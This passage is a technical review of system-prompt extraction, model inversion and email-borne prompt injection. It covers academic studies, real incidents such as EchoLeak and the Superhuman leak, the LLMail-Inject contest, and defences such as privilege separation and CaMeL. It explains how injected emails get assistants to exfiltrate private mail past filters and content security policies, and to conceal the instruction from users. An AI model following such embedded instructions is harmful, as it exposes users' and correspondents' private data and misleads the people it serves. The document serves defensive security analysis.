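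*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) examines the list of probabilities that a model computes for the next token. For Llama 2, an open model from Meta, the list has 32,000 entries, one for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers replaced one word with a synonym in the first sentence of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's lists at later points in the text. Small differences persisted well beyond the replaced word, many of them among very unlikely tokens, so the list retains a trace of much earlier words.

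They then ran 2.33 million prompts through Llama 2, saved the probability list for each, and trained a second, much smaller model to reconstruct the prompt from that list. This inverter recovered 27 percent of unseen prompts exactly from the basic version of Llama 2 and 23 percent from the chat version. Handwritten extraction requests recovered none from the chat version. But the inverter could only handle prompts of up to 64 tokens, and the mail sorter's prompt is several times longer.

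Most services don't return the full list of next-token probabilities, but some let developers add a bias to a token's score. The smallest bias that makes token i the most likely equals log p_top − log pᵢ, where p_top is the probability of the token that ranked first without the bias. An attacker can find this bias by binary search and repeat the process for each token to reconstruct the list. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, estimate that this takes hundreds of thousands of queries for a single prompt.

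Most of those queries turn out to be unnecessary. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use the fact that a model computes all its probabilities from one internal list of D numbers, h. Each token i has a fixed list wᵢ of the same length, and for any token i and a reference token V,

log pᵢ − log p_V = (wᵢ − w_V) · h

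The left side contains only probabilities, and the right side is linear in h. About D such differences therefore contain the same information as the full list. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, this reduces the number of probabilities needed from 100,277 to an estimated 4,600.

Nazir and colleagues used the saving to collect probabilities at many successive steps of an answer, because some parts of a prompt influence only later words. With 64 steps, they recovered 51 percent of short prompts exactly from the chat version of Llama 2. System prompts were much harder to recover. On BLEU, which scores two texts from 0 to 100 on the short word sequences they share, the inverter reached 79.4 for ordinary prompts but only 7.7 and 10.8 for two collections of system prompts. The researchers suspect that models learn in training not to reveal system messages. Another likely reason is that the inverter was trained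 mostly on short instructions.

A provider can block this attack by removing the bias setting. The attack threatens people who build on a model's programming interface more than the mail sorter, because the mail sorter's customers never see the model's probabilities.

### Working backwards from ordinary answers

Morris and colleagues concluded that the only foolproof protection was to return only text and turn off the randomness in the model's choice of words. Six months later, Zhang and colleagues showed that text alone can be enough to recover the instructions. Their method uses 64 short answers to unremarkable questions, such as what the application can do. They collected those answers with the randomness on, but different questions would produce different answers even with it off.

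The inverter is a small model that was trained to map GPT-3.5's answers back to the system prompts behind them. For the training data, GPT-3.5 wrote 25,000 system prompts based on the names and descriptions of real GPTs, the customised chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, and then produced answers with each prompt as its instructions. The inverter's encoder, which takes in the answers, processes each one separately, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of answers rather than its square. Training took about four hours on one graphics processor. Filters that look for suspicious requests don't help against this method, because it doesn't make any.

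In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) use the target model to write out the recovered prompt. They train only an encoder, first to give similar representations to answers that came from the same prompt, and then to produce representations from which the target can reconstruct that prompt. This requires the target model's weights, the numbers set during training. An attacker can get these when a company publishes the model behind its web service, as the makers of Qwen and DeepSeek have done.

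*PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) generates a prompt from a single answer by the target model. The researchers first have the target write a text starting from each token in its vocabulary. They then reverse these texts and train a new model on them to predict the previous token instead of the next. After further training on 400 real prompts, the new model can continue an answer backwards into a prompt.

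The reported "exact match" rate is 64.8 percent, but the average token F1 is 63.6. Token F1 measures how many tokens two texts share and is 100 for identical texts, so if 64.8 percent of the prompts had matched completely, the average would be at least 64.8. The "exact match" rate therefore probably includes some incomplete recoveries. The test prompts were also users' requests of about 25 to 30 tokens, which are much easier to recover than a system prompt.

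| Method | What the attacker needs | Training data | Short user prompts | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | One full list of probabilities | 2.33 million prompts | 23% exact | BLEU 9.6, as measured by Ye and colleagues |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 text answers | 30,000 user prompts or 25,000 synthetic system prompts | 21% exact | BLEU 36.8 on synthetic prompts, 6.4 on real ones |
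| Nazir and colleagues | Probabilities at up to 64 steps | About 2 million prompts | 51% exact | BLEU 7.7 and 10.8 |
| Ye and colleagues | The weights, and 8 answers for a system prompt | 15,000 prompts per collection | On average 4.77 BLEU points above earlier methods, over both kinds of prompt | See left |
| Suhail and colleagues | One text answer, plus raw text from a target model for training | The target's own text and 400 prompts | Not comparable | Not tested |

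The exact recoveries in the table are for the chat version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Nazir and colleagues reached 33 percent on its successor, Llama 3, though with fewer steps, and attributed the drop to Llama 3's more thorough training. None of these studies tested a current flagship model with a long commercial system prompt.

### The wording and the rules

None of these methods reliably recovers the wording of a system prompt. Ye and colleagues tested five existing approaches on 500 synthetic system prompts, and none recovered any prompt exactly. Zhang and colleagues consider exact wording unnecessary for an attacker who wants to clone an application, because a prompt that makes a model behave the same way is enough.

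By that standard their results look better. For real GPT Store prompts, the BLEU score was only 6.4, but cosine similarity was 89.9. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts' meaning and reaches 100 when they point in the same direction. A weak baseline in Morris and colleagues' experiments, with a BLEU score of 4.0, still got 77.9, so almost any plausible guess scores well. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether the original and recovered prompts would probably produce similar outputs. It answered yes for 19 of the 29 prompts (65.5 percent). The sample is small, and the researchers call the measure noisy, but the result suggests that inversion often recovers the general purpose of a real application.

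The details are less reliable. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, the original prompt was a question about whether John Steinbeck won the Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men*. The inverter returned a question of the same form about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize. Used on the mail sorter, such a tool might correctly show that some senders are exempt but get their names wrong.

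Rules that rarely apply are also hard to recover. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user enters a keyword, and then as a technology forecaster. An attacker who doesn't know the keyword sees only the historian's answers, so Zhang and colleagues' method would recover only that half of the prompt.

A customer can learn some rules much faster by sending harmless test emails than by copying the prompt's text. Suppose the mail sorter's prompt says to label a message urgent if it sets a deadline within three days. That sentence has about 60 characters, so copying it through labels would take at least 30 messages. A customer who suspects a cutoff between 1 and 30 days can find it with five ordinary test emails by halving the range each time, as long as the model applies the rule consistently. The model doesn't have to disobey anything,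 so an instruction to keep the prompt confidential makes no difference. The list of exempt senders is harder to find this way, because the customer must guess a sender before testing it.

The API key is irrelevant to whether a message is spam, so no sensible set of test emails would reveal its characters. An inverter trained on ordinary prompts could at best guess that a key exists. To get the key itself, an attacker needs the model to copy it into some output.

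## How extraction is confirmed and how often it succeeds

If a customer asks an LLM-based mail sorter for its instructions and gets back 400 words about phishing, spam and deadlines, the text may be the system prompt or the model's guess at one. Models can write prompts about as good as those people write, so neither the customer nor a researcher counting leaks can easily tell which it is. A leak rate therefore means little without knowing how the leaks were confirmed.

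### Tests against a known prompt

In a laboratory, researchers can choose the prompt themselves and compare the model's answer with it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, defined two tests for this case. If p is the true prompt and g is the attacker's guess, then

exact match: every sentence of p appears in g, character for character

approximate match: LCS(p, g) / |p| ≥ 0.9

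Here |p| is the number of tokens in the prompt, and LCS is the length of the longest series of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Exact match misses some real leaks, because a single changed capital letter makes a guess fail. The approximate test allows small differences, but a guess at the mail sorter's prompt could pass with a tenth of the text missing, including the whole API key. Added text doesn't count against a guess either, so a passing guess could contain a dozen invented rules.

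The choice between exact and approximate match can greatly change the measured leak rate. In one study, researchers tried to extract prompts from 11 models, using three collections of prompts, one of which held 153 role descriptions that resemble real system prompts. The smallest Llama 2 chat model leaked 14.4 percent of these role descriptions by exact match and 76.5 percent by approximate match. GPT-4 leaked 68.0 and 94.1 percent. These models are obsolete, but leak rates for newer models depend just as much on how a match is defined.

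Later studies often compare meaning instead, using cosine similarity. This catches paraphrases, which both word-based tests miss, but loose guesses also score well, as in the inversion experiments, and even refusals can. When Yang and colleagues tested their defence, two of the three models often refused and then explained why in language that resembled the prompt. Those two models' outputs averaged a similarity of about 0.4, although a grading model rated the content they disclosed at only 1.57 and 2.06 on a scale from 1 to 10. The third model refused briefly and had a similarity of 0.13.

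### Confirming a leak without the prompt

Researchers who attack a real product usually have no copy of the prompt to compare with, so they check whether repeated requests return the same text, since an invented prompt ought to vary. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito trained a small model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the prompt an answer contained, given the other answers. When this estimate was high, the answer was correct more than 90 percent of the time for all but one of the models they examined.

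That figure is less impressive than it seems because, with several of the models, more than 90 percent of all guesses passed the approximate test. Approving every guess would have worked nearly as well. The result shows that consistency can separate good copies from bad ones, but every service in the experiment had a secret prompt, so the experiment did not test what happens when there is no prompt to copy.

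A model can also leave out the same things every time. The researchers repeatedly extracted a system prompt from Claude 3 Sonnet and got the same text. It lacked three sentences from a published version dated nine days earlier and contained a new one. They thought it plausible that Anthropic had updated the prompt in between, and they may well be right. But all three missing sentences were about stereotypes or contested views, and a model that habitually skipped them would also have returned the same text each time.

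Matching answers to different questions are better evidence that extracted text is real than matching answers to the same question repeated, because the wording of a single question may lead the model to invent the same text each time. However, a model with a stock description of itself can also give matching answers to different questions without revealing its actual prompt.

Evidence from outside the model is stronger. A developer can confirm that a leaked text is genuine, as Microsoft did with Sydney, but many developers can't be reached or don't answer. They may also fail to recognise paragraphs that the platform added. Some products install software on the customer's computer with the prompt inside, so researchers can unpack it and compare the prompt with the extracted text. The installed version may be out of date, and the company's servers may add text that isn't in the package. This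 check also works only for products whose makers ship the prompt to customers, and those makers may not have tried very hard to hide it elsewhere.

An exact secret in the output can confirm that the extraction worked, since a model has practically no chance of inventing a working 40-character key. In Yang and colleagues' survey, for example, the developer of a popular travel planner cancelled its mapping key after the researchers reported it, which would have been pointless if the model had made the key up.

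### The survey of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues selected 200 applications, varied in popularity, function and category, from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu AgentBuilder and Tencent Yuanqi. GPT Store and Poe mainly host applications that consist of little more than a system prompt, while the other four also support tools and multi-step workflows. The published results identify the platforms only by letter.

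The researchers collected extraction queries from public security communities and sent each query to each application ten times. Where they could reach the developer, they asked for confirmation. Otherwise they counted a possible leak if the suspected text appeared in at least 7 of the 10 answers with consistent meaning. Two researchers then read the logs separately, and both had to agree.

| Platform | A | B | C | D | E | F |
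|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks among 200 applications | 178 | 181 | 186 | 162 | 170 | 187 |
| Leak rate | 89.0% | 90.5% | 93.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% | 93.5% |

The 1,064 leaks amount to 88.7 percent of the sample.

The 7-of-10 rule is strict about leaks that come and go. If a query succeeds with probability p each time, independently, the chance that it passes the rule is

P = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7, 8, 9, 10

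where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of 10. A query that works half the time passes only 17 percent of the time, and one that works 30 percent of the time passes about 1 percent of the time. Yet an attacker who sent that second query ten times would have a 97 percent chance of at least one success. The survey partly makes up for this by trying many queries, since one reliable query is enough, but it could still miss applications that a patient attacker would break.

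The rule can also accept a false extraction, because a consistently invented prompt passes it. Yang and colleagues contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that anyone could extract their prompts, but the paper doesn't report how many leaks the developers confirmed. Complete inventions are probably rare in this sample, because nearly all such applications have a system prompt to leak. Paraphrases and partial copies are a bigger concern, since the rule requires only consistent meaning. The 88.7 percent is best read as the share of applications that leaked the substance of their instructions, and the share that leaked them word for word may be much lower.

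Other studies of public applications have found similar rates. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, exposed the system prompts of most of the GPTs they tested. Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, did the same for over 80 percent of the most popular GPTs, which then ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5. Newer models had not solved the problem two years later, at least in the GPT Store.

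The survey by Yang and colleagues is not the first large-scale measurement of prompt leakage in real applications, as they claim, though it may be the first to cover so many platforms. Wu and colleagues cite a five-month study of the 10,000 most popular GPTs that found nearly 90 percent of system prompts exposed. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) also tested for seven weaknesses, including prompt leakage.

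### What the leaked prompts contained

Yang and colleagues sorted the contents of the leaked prompts into six kinds. The approximate counts below assume the percentages refer to all 1,064 leaks.

| Content | Share of leaks | Applications | What it included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task logic | 100% | 1,064 | The task and its operating rules |
| Workflow details | 5.1% | 54 | Tool calls, workflow names, input and output parameters |
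| Knowledge-base content | 4.7% | 50 | Private documents attached to the application |
| Developers' personal data | 2.9% | 31 | Names, email and home addresses, phone numbers |
| Access secrets | 1.6% | 17 | API keys, private service addresses, system identifiers |
| Internal instructions | 0.8% | 9 | Rules for resisting jailbreaks and injection |

The first row is true almost by definition, because a reviewer would hardly recognise a text as a system prompt if it didn't describe a task. The figures in the other rows may be too low, because a paraphrased leak can preserve every rule and still lose a phone number or a key. The 17 applications with access secrets may not all have leaked a usable key, because that category also covers private addresses and identifiers.

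The internal instructions came mainly from Platform A and contained proprietary rules for defending the underlying model, which the applications' developers may not have known about.

### The 41 models in *Just Ask*

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a 100 percent success rate against 41 commercial models. They reached the models through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. Twelve were available only as a service, 23 had publicly released weights, and 6 were modified versions of other models. An automated coding agent made up to 20 attempts on each model and adjusted its approach based on the results.

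For most of these models there was no known prompt, so success meant consistency:

consistency score = (self-consistency + cross-consistency) / 2

Self-consistency is the similarity between answers to the same kind of request, and cross-consistency is the similarity between answers to different kinds. A score of 0.7 or more counted as a successful extraction.

The headline figure depends heavily on that threshold. Of the 41 models, 37 pass at 0.75, 30 at 0.80, and only 19, or 46.3 percent, at 0.85. The researchers chose 0.7 after looking at how the scores were distributed, and the lowest score was 0.715. Five models had a cross-consistency below 0.7 and passed only because it was averaged with their higher self-consistency, which measures how alike their answers to repeated requests were. These component scores need caution because the results table gives both for every model, but according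 to its caption, the researchers recorded self-consistency for only two models and cross-consistency for 32.

A more basic problem is that consistent answers can be false. In the paper's worked example of a success, two answers with a similarity of 0.891 describe an assistant that tries to be helpful, safe and honest and declines harmful requests. Almost any commercial chat model could give both answers without a system prompt, because it was trained to behave that way.

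Zheng and colleagues classified 68 percent of the extractions as weak, meaning they yielded a basic identity and generic guidelines. Another 29 percent had specific rules and priorities. Only one model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, supplied actual prompt text.

Eleven of the 41 models also gave the wrong company as their developer. Step3, made by StepFun, answered StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the agent asked, and still passed with a score of 0.77. The researchers attribute these errors to training data that contained other models' output. That explanation is sensible, but it undermines the success rate, because if a model's answer about its developer came from training, the rest of the "extracted prompt" may have too.

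### Was there a prompt to extract?

Zheng and colleagues do not report checking that each of the 41 models had a system prompt. Researchers who call a model through an API take the developer's place, so there may be no system prompt unless they send one. The provider can add its own text, as OpenAI's Model Spec allows, and the company hosting an open model might do the same. Grok clearly had some hidden text.

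Such a check would be fairly easy for the models with public weights. The researchers could run one of these models on their own machine with an empty system prompt, make the same requests and calculate the same score. If the model still reached 0.7, the test would be measuring how consistently it describes itself. Until someone does this, the 100 percent figure shows only that all 41 models gave reasonably stable descriptions of their behaviour, not how many leaked a prompt.

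The paper does include comparisons with known prompts, and these are more informative:

| Target | Source of the known prompt | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A sub-agent of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant | Unpacked software package | 0.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Prompt published by xAI | 0.89 |
| Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant | Public source code | 0.872 |
| Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line assistant | Public source code | 0.671 |

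The Claude Code match is convincing because both texts restrict the sub-agent to reading files, in much the same terms. If the 0.7 threshold applied to accuracy, the Codex result would have missed it. All four companies had made the relevant prompt available in some form, so their products may be easier targets than one whose owner has tried to keep its prompt off customers' machines.

In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues gave four models a known prompt of 1,168 tokens and allowed three attempts on each. The best similarity ranged from 0.727 for GPT-4o to 0.812 for Gemini Flash. This is reasonable evidence that such models reveal at least the substance of their actual prompts.

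The researchers also report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt, and use it to justify relying on consistency elsewhere. That correlation necessarily comes from cases where a true prompt existed. High consistency can also go with mediocre accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the 41 models, had a consistency score of 0.874, but in a controlled test without any protective instruction, its answers reached a similarity of only 0.600 to the known prompt. Even that score may overstate its accuracy, because the researchers built the test prompts from the models' earlier answers about themselves, so a model could score well by repeating its usual self-description instead of copying the prompt.

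The researchers originally planned a stricter measure, and earlier versions of the controlled test had API keys and similar secrets in the prompts. They dropped these secrets partly because they "proved impractical to extract". A paraphrase could reveal the mail sorter's sorting rules, but a thief can use its key only if every character is right. Exact secrets do sometimes leak, though, as the travel planner's key did.

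### Mail filters and label-only classifiers

Yang and colleagues tested public applications that anyone can open and question, while Zheng and colleagues tested general-purpose models that answer in free text. Neither study included enterprise mail filters or classifiers that return only a label. The results therefore apply most directly to the mail sorter's summary feature, where a customer types a request and reads a written answer. If a confidentiality instruction is that feature's only protection, its developer should probably expect the rules to leak, as they did from many applications in the larger survey that also had such an instruction.

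The sorting feature is harder to judge. Its code puts the attacker's email in the middle of a template, whereas Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito assumed that the attacker's text comes last. They expected prompts to be harder to extract when more of the developer's text follows, but didn't test this. The label is also too short for the usual checks. If ten emails all come back as "normal", the answers are consistent but reveal nothing about the prompt.

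A vendor could measure its own classifier more easily than an outsider could, because it knows the prompt. It could put a random string into a test copy, have testers try to recover it from the labels, and count the messages they needed. A reasonably long string would be nearly impossible to guess, so recovering it would be strong evidence of extraction. This test would measure only exact copying, so the vendor would need a separate one to measure how many of the prompt's rules someone could work out by sending ordinary email.

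## How a hostile email can expose data from a mailbox

An attacker needs only a customer's email address to get at their private mail. The attacker sends the customer a message containing instructions for the model and waits for the customer to ask for a summary. This requires less access than extracting the mail sorter's rules, for which a fraudster has to buy a subscription and question the model.

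While a leaked prompt mainly hurts the company that wrote it, leaked mail can hurt the customer and the people who wrote to them, such as a doctor or a lawyer, who had no say in how the mail sorter handles text.

### The path through the mail sorter

Suppose a customer asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and one of them is the hostile email. Private mail can leak only if four conditions hold.

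1. The stranger's email enters the context. The mail sorter's code fetches recent messages and includes this one.
2. The model treats part of the email as an instruction.
3. Private mail is within reach. The same context contains a bank statement and a lawyer's letter, so the model can copy from them.
4. An output channel leads outside the customer's account.

The fourth condition can be met even though the summary appears only on the customer's screen, if the page that shows it also displays images. A browser fetches an image by contacting the address where it is stored. If the model writes an image address on the attacker's server and includes part of the lawyer's letter in it, the browser sends that text to the attacker as soon as the page loads. The domain lookup could also leak data, because the rating service may query the name server of any domain it is asked about, and the attacker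 may run that server.

Write E, I, D and O for the four conditions. The chance that one summary leaks something is then

P(leak) = P(E) × P(I | E) × P(D | E, I) × P(O | E, I, D)

where each factor assumes that the earlier conditions hold. If any factor is zero, so is the product. The second factor depends on the model's training, which can make it small but not zero. If it is 2 percent and the other three are 1, an attacker who emails 1,000 customers can expect about 20 leaks when each of them asks for one summary. The other three factors depend mainly on ordinary software, which can set them to exactly zero.

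The mail sorter's existing features show how the path from a hostile email to exposed data can be blocked. Each sorting call contains only one email, so an attacker can target at most the prompt and the API key, not other private mail. If the customer asks for a summary of mail from colleagues only, a stranger's text never enters the context. If the page shows plain text and the model has no lookup tool, the model may follow the attacker's instructions completely without sending any data out.

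### Copilot, Superhuman and nanobot

Researchers have used hostile emails to expose mailbox data in several real products. The best-known case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security's Aim Labs found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions using their own mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack got past Microsoft's safeguards one after another.

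Microsoft's classifier for injected commands missed the hostile email because it read like a routine request to a colleague. An output filter removed links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in a less common format. The page's content security policy, which lists the domains the browser may contact, blocked the attacker's server. But it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other addresses on request, and this service passed the data on to the attacker's server. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee had no indication of where the odd answer came from.

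Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim doesn't have to open or click anything, though the victim here did have to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and the details became public on 11 June under the catalogue number CVE-2025-32711. The company said customers had nothing to install and it had no evidence of real attacks.

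*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide the results in a link. That attack needed a click, so EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, may well be the first zero-click case. Reddy and Gujral go further and call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "being weaponized" to take data from a production AI system. That claim is too strong, because the earlier attack also took data from Copilot and because nobody is known to have stolen anything with EchoLeak, which makes both attacks demonstrations.

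Superhuman, an email product now under the same owner as Grammarly, had a similar flaw. *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a test in which a user asked the assistant to summarise the last hour's mail while a hostile message sat unopened in the inbox. The assistant sent out the full text of several emails in a single answer, including financial, legal and medical material. In another test it sent out parts of more than 40 emails. Superhuman's content security policy allowed a Google domain where anybody can set up a form to collect data, so the attacker didn't need a server. A second route bypassed the policy because the assistant's web search could open any address.

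PromptArmor reported the first flaw on Friday, 5 December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and released a first repair on Tuesday. It released more repairs until 11 January 2026, and PromptArmor published its findings the next day. PromptArmor describes only its own tests and mentions no attacks on customers.

An attacker could exploit nanobot, a personal AI assistant, without the owner asking it a question. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33654 Detail*, a March 2026 entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the program automatically checked a mailbox and treated its contents as highly trusted input, so anyone who knew the address could email it orders and use its system tools. Version 0.1.6 fixed this. GitHub rated the flaw's severity 8.9 out of 10, and its rating includes the code for a flaw with a public working demonstration but no reported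 attacks.

### ChatGPT's connection to Gmail

In September 2026 the security company Check Point reported a ChatGPT flaw that could also expose a victim's mail. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026), the victim had to paste in a hostile prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT with one in its configuration; the prompt did not arrive by email. The victim's next ordinary message then started a hidden task. In Check Point's demonstration, ChatGPT answered the visible question, read data from the victim's connected Gmail account and passed it to the attacker's account.

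The data got out through an internal OpenAI service for software packages. ChatGPT runs code in separate environments that are supposed to be isolated from one another, but all of them had access to this service. One account could write text into a package's description, and another could read it. According to the Finnish outlet ETN, the only visible sign was a small label showing that ChatGPT had communicated with Gmail. The route had closed by the time Check Point finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the package service.

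Other demonstrations against ChatGPT began with an email. In 2025, the security company Radware showed that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent collect data from a Gmail inbox and send it out. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in June, and it was fixed in early August, according to Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent*. eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets* describes ZombieAgent, a later Radware demonstration in which the data left through OpenAI's servers. A content security policy cannot stop this, because it governs only the victim's browser. In PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data*, a malicious email exposed the complete contents of other emails through an OpenAI agent for everyday tasks, without human approval at any step.

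| Case | Where the instructions were | Effect | Repair | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An email | Data from mail and files left the company | May 2025 | None, according to Microsoft |
| Superhuman | An email | Full text of several emails, parts of over 40 | December 2025 to January 2026 | PromptArmor mentions none |
| nanobot | An email | Control of the assistant and its tools | Version 0.1.6 | None reported when GitHub rated it |
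| ChatGPT and Gmail | A pasted prompt, shared chat or custom GPT | Gmail data reached another account | Route closed before publication in September 2026 | Shown as a proof of concept |

These cases show that the path works in widely used products, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals use it. A victim might never notice a successful attack, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that none took place. However, researchers found all four flaws by looking for them, and vendors generally fixed them before the details became public.

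### Injections in real phishing mail

Criminals now send emails that contain instructions for AI assistants. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the email security company Barracuda described one such phishing campaign on 7 October 2026. The sample message looked like internal correspondence. It came from a public-sector domain, had the same mailbox as sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score.

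Each message targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. It carried a password-protected attachment, with the password in the email's text, that led to stolen credentials or malware. It also contained hidden text that could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent, so a recipient who had overlooked the email might open it because of the assistant's summary.

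This campaign is evidence that attackers are trying indirect injection against mailboxes. But it used the assistant to push a person toward an attachment, which is much easier than getting private mail out because the summary only has to reach its usual reader. Barracuda also listed data leaks among the things an injected instruction could request. Mascellino's account describes no case in which an assistant followed an injected instruction and private mail left the mailbox, and Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. The account therefore can't be used to estimate a success rate.

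Barracuda found that attackers often hid the instructions in invisible text, comments in the email's code, encoded data or characters that take up no space. It recommends removing these before a model reads the message. This is sensible and takes little effort, but it only catches hidden instructions. PromptArmor used white text on a white background in its attack on Superhuman and noted that visible text would have worked too.

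### A contest with 839 participants

The incidents show that attacks can succeed, but not how hard they are. The best public evidence on their difficulty is a contest that Microsoft researchers and others ran between December 2024 and April 2025, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant. A simulated user then asked the assistant a fixed question, and a participant won if their email made the assistant send a message the user hadn't requested. Participants made 461,640 submissions, which contained 208,095 different texts.

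The contest had four levels. The assistant summarised two emails at the first level and ten at the second. At the third, a search chose the ten emails most relevant to the user's question, so the hostile email also had to rank among those ten. The fourth level worked the same way, but the attacker had to extract a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Of the four levels, this one most closely resembles stealing a customer's mail.

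Every level was available with five defences:

- Spotlighting marks the text of the emails and tells the model not to follow instructions inside it.
- A text classifier, Microsoft's Prompt Shield, looks for signs of injection in the wording.
- TaskTracker compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed.
- An LLM judge is a model that reads the input and flags injections.
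- The last option combined all of these.

The two target models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, brought the total to 40 combinations. Participants knew which defence they faced and learned after each try which steps had worked, but they never saw the assistant's answer.

Fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 371,000 submissions in the first phase succeeded completely. The assistant retrieved 362,000 of them, and the defences missed 180,000 of those. Roughly 3,000 of the missed emails made the assistant send the right content to the right address. Another 21,400 would have done the same if a defence had not caught them, so detection stopped about 88 percent of the emails that would otherwise have succeeded. The detected emails were also more effective, since 19 percent of them made the model use the sending tool, compared with 4 percent of the undetected ones. Attackers apparently had to weaken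 their instructions to disguise them.

The share of submissions that succeed is a poor guide to the risk, because much of the total consists of failed drafts. A more useful figure is the share of teams that eventually beat a defence after trying to. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini at the fourth level, with the average number of failed tries by the teams that did succeed:

| Defence | Teams that beat it | Tries before first success |
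|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60.0% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | Not given |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 535 |
| All combined | 16.6% | Not given |

One team in six extracted the forecast with every defence active at once. The averages in the last column are only a rough measure of effort, because results varied greatly between teams. Real attackers would get less help than the contestants, who had feedback on each step. But an attacker who subscribes to the product can practise on their own mailbox until an email works.

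The organisers strengthened the defences for a second phase, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the second phase used only the first two levels, so no one tried to extract data from another email. Abdelnabi and colleagues changed several defences at once, so they can't tell which change helped.

They later reran the defences on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made a model use the sending tool. The text classifiers caught 60 to 68 percent, the LLM judge 99.4 percent, and the best combination 99.8 percent, which still leaves about 50 working attacks. Text classifiers do badly because genuine work email is also full of instructions. A judge can check whether the user asked for the action, but it adds another model call, and an attacker can try to mislead it too.

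Newer models resisted better, though not as well as their scores on older tests would suggest. When the researchers replayed the collected attacks unchanged, the attacks succeeded 58 percent of the time against GPT-4o, 47 percent against GPT-5 mini and 22.8 percent against GPT-5 with high reasoning. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, failed 32 percent of the time, compared with under 5 percent on earlier benchmarks. Those benchmarks mostly repeat a few fixed templates, whereas many of the contest emails read like messages from a hurried colleague.

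GPT-5.4 then wrote 500 new attacks based on the techniques that had worked. Ninety of them succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and ten (2 percent) against GPT-5.2. The GPT-5.2 rate is much lower than the earlier rates, but nobody revised these emails after a failure, so a persistent attacker would probably do better. None of the models tested is a current flagship.

### Separating reading from acting

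None of the 208,095 attack texts could have succeeded against an assistant that could not send messages. Privilege separation is based on this idea. It splits a product so that no component both reads untrusted mail and can act.

In the mail sorter, the reading component would be a model call with one email and no tools. It returns a label and a one-sentence reason. Ordinary code checks that the label is one of the four allowed, and any component that acts on the result, for instance by moving the message to a folder, receives only the checked label. The reason has to go straight to the screen, because if a model with tools read it, a hostile email could use it to pass instructions to that model.

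Some tasks require an assistant to use information from an email, such as when a customer asks it to send a report to the address in Anna's last email. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes a system called CaMeL for such cases. One model sees only the customer's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads Anna's email and returns the address. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a set of rules before every tool call.

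A hostile email cannot add a step to the program, because the first model wrote it without reading any mail. The email might still supply a false address, so the rules have to determine who may receive the report. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for software agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84 percent for a system without them. That is a fairly small loss for protection that doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The loss is greater for open-ended requests. If the customer tells the assistant to do whatever Anna asks in her email, the first model can't write the program, because the steps are in the mail.

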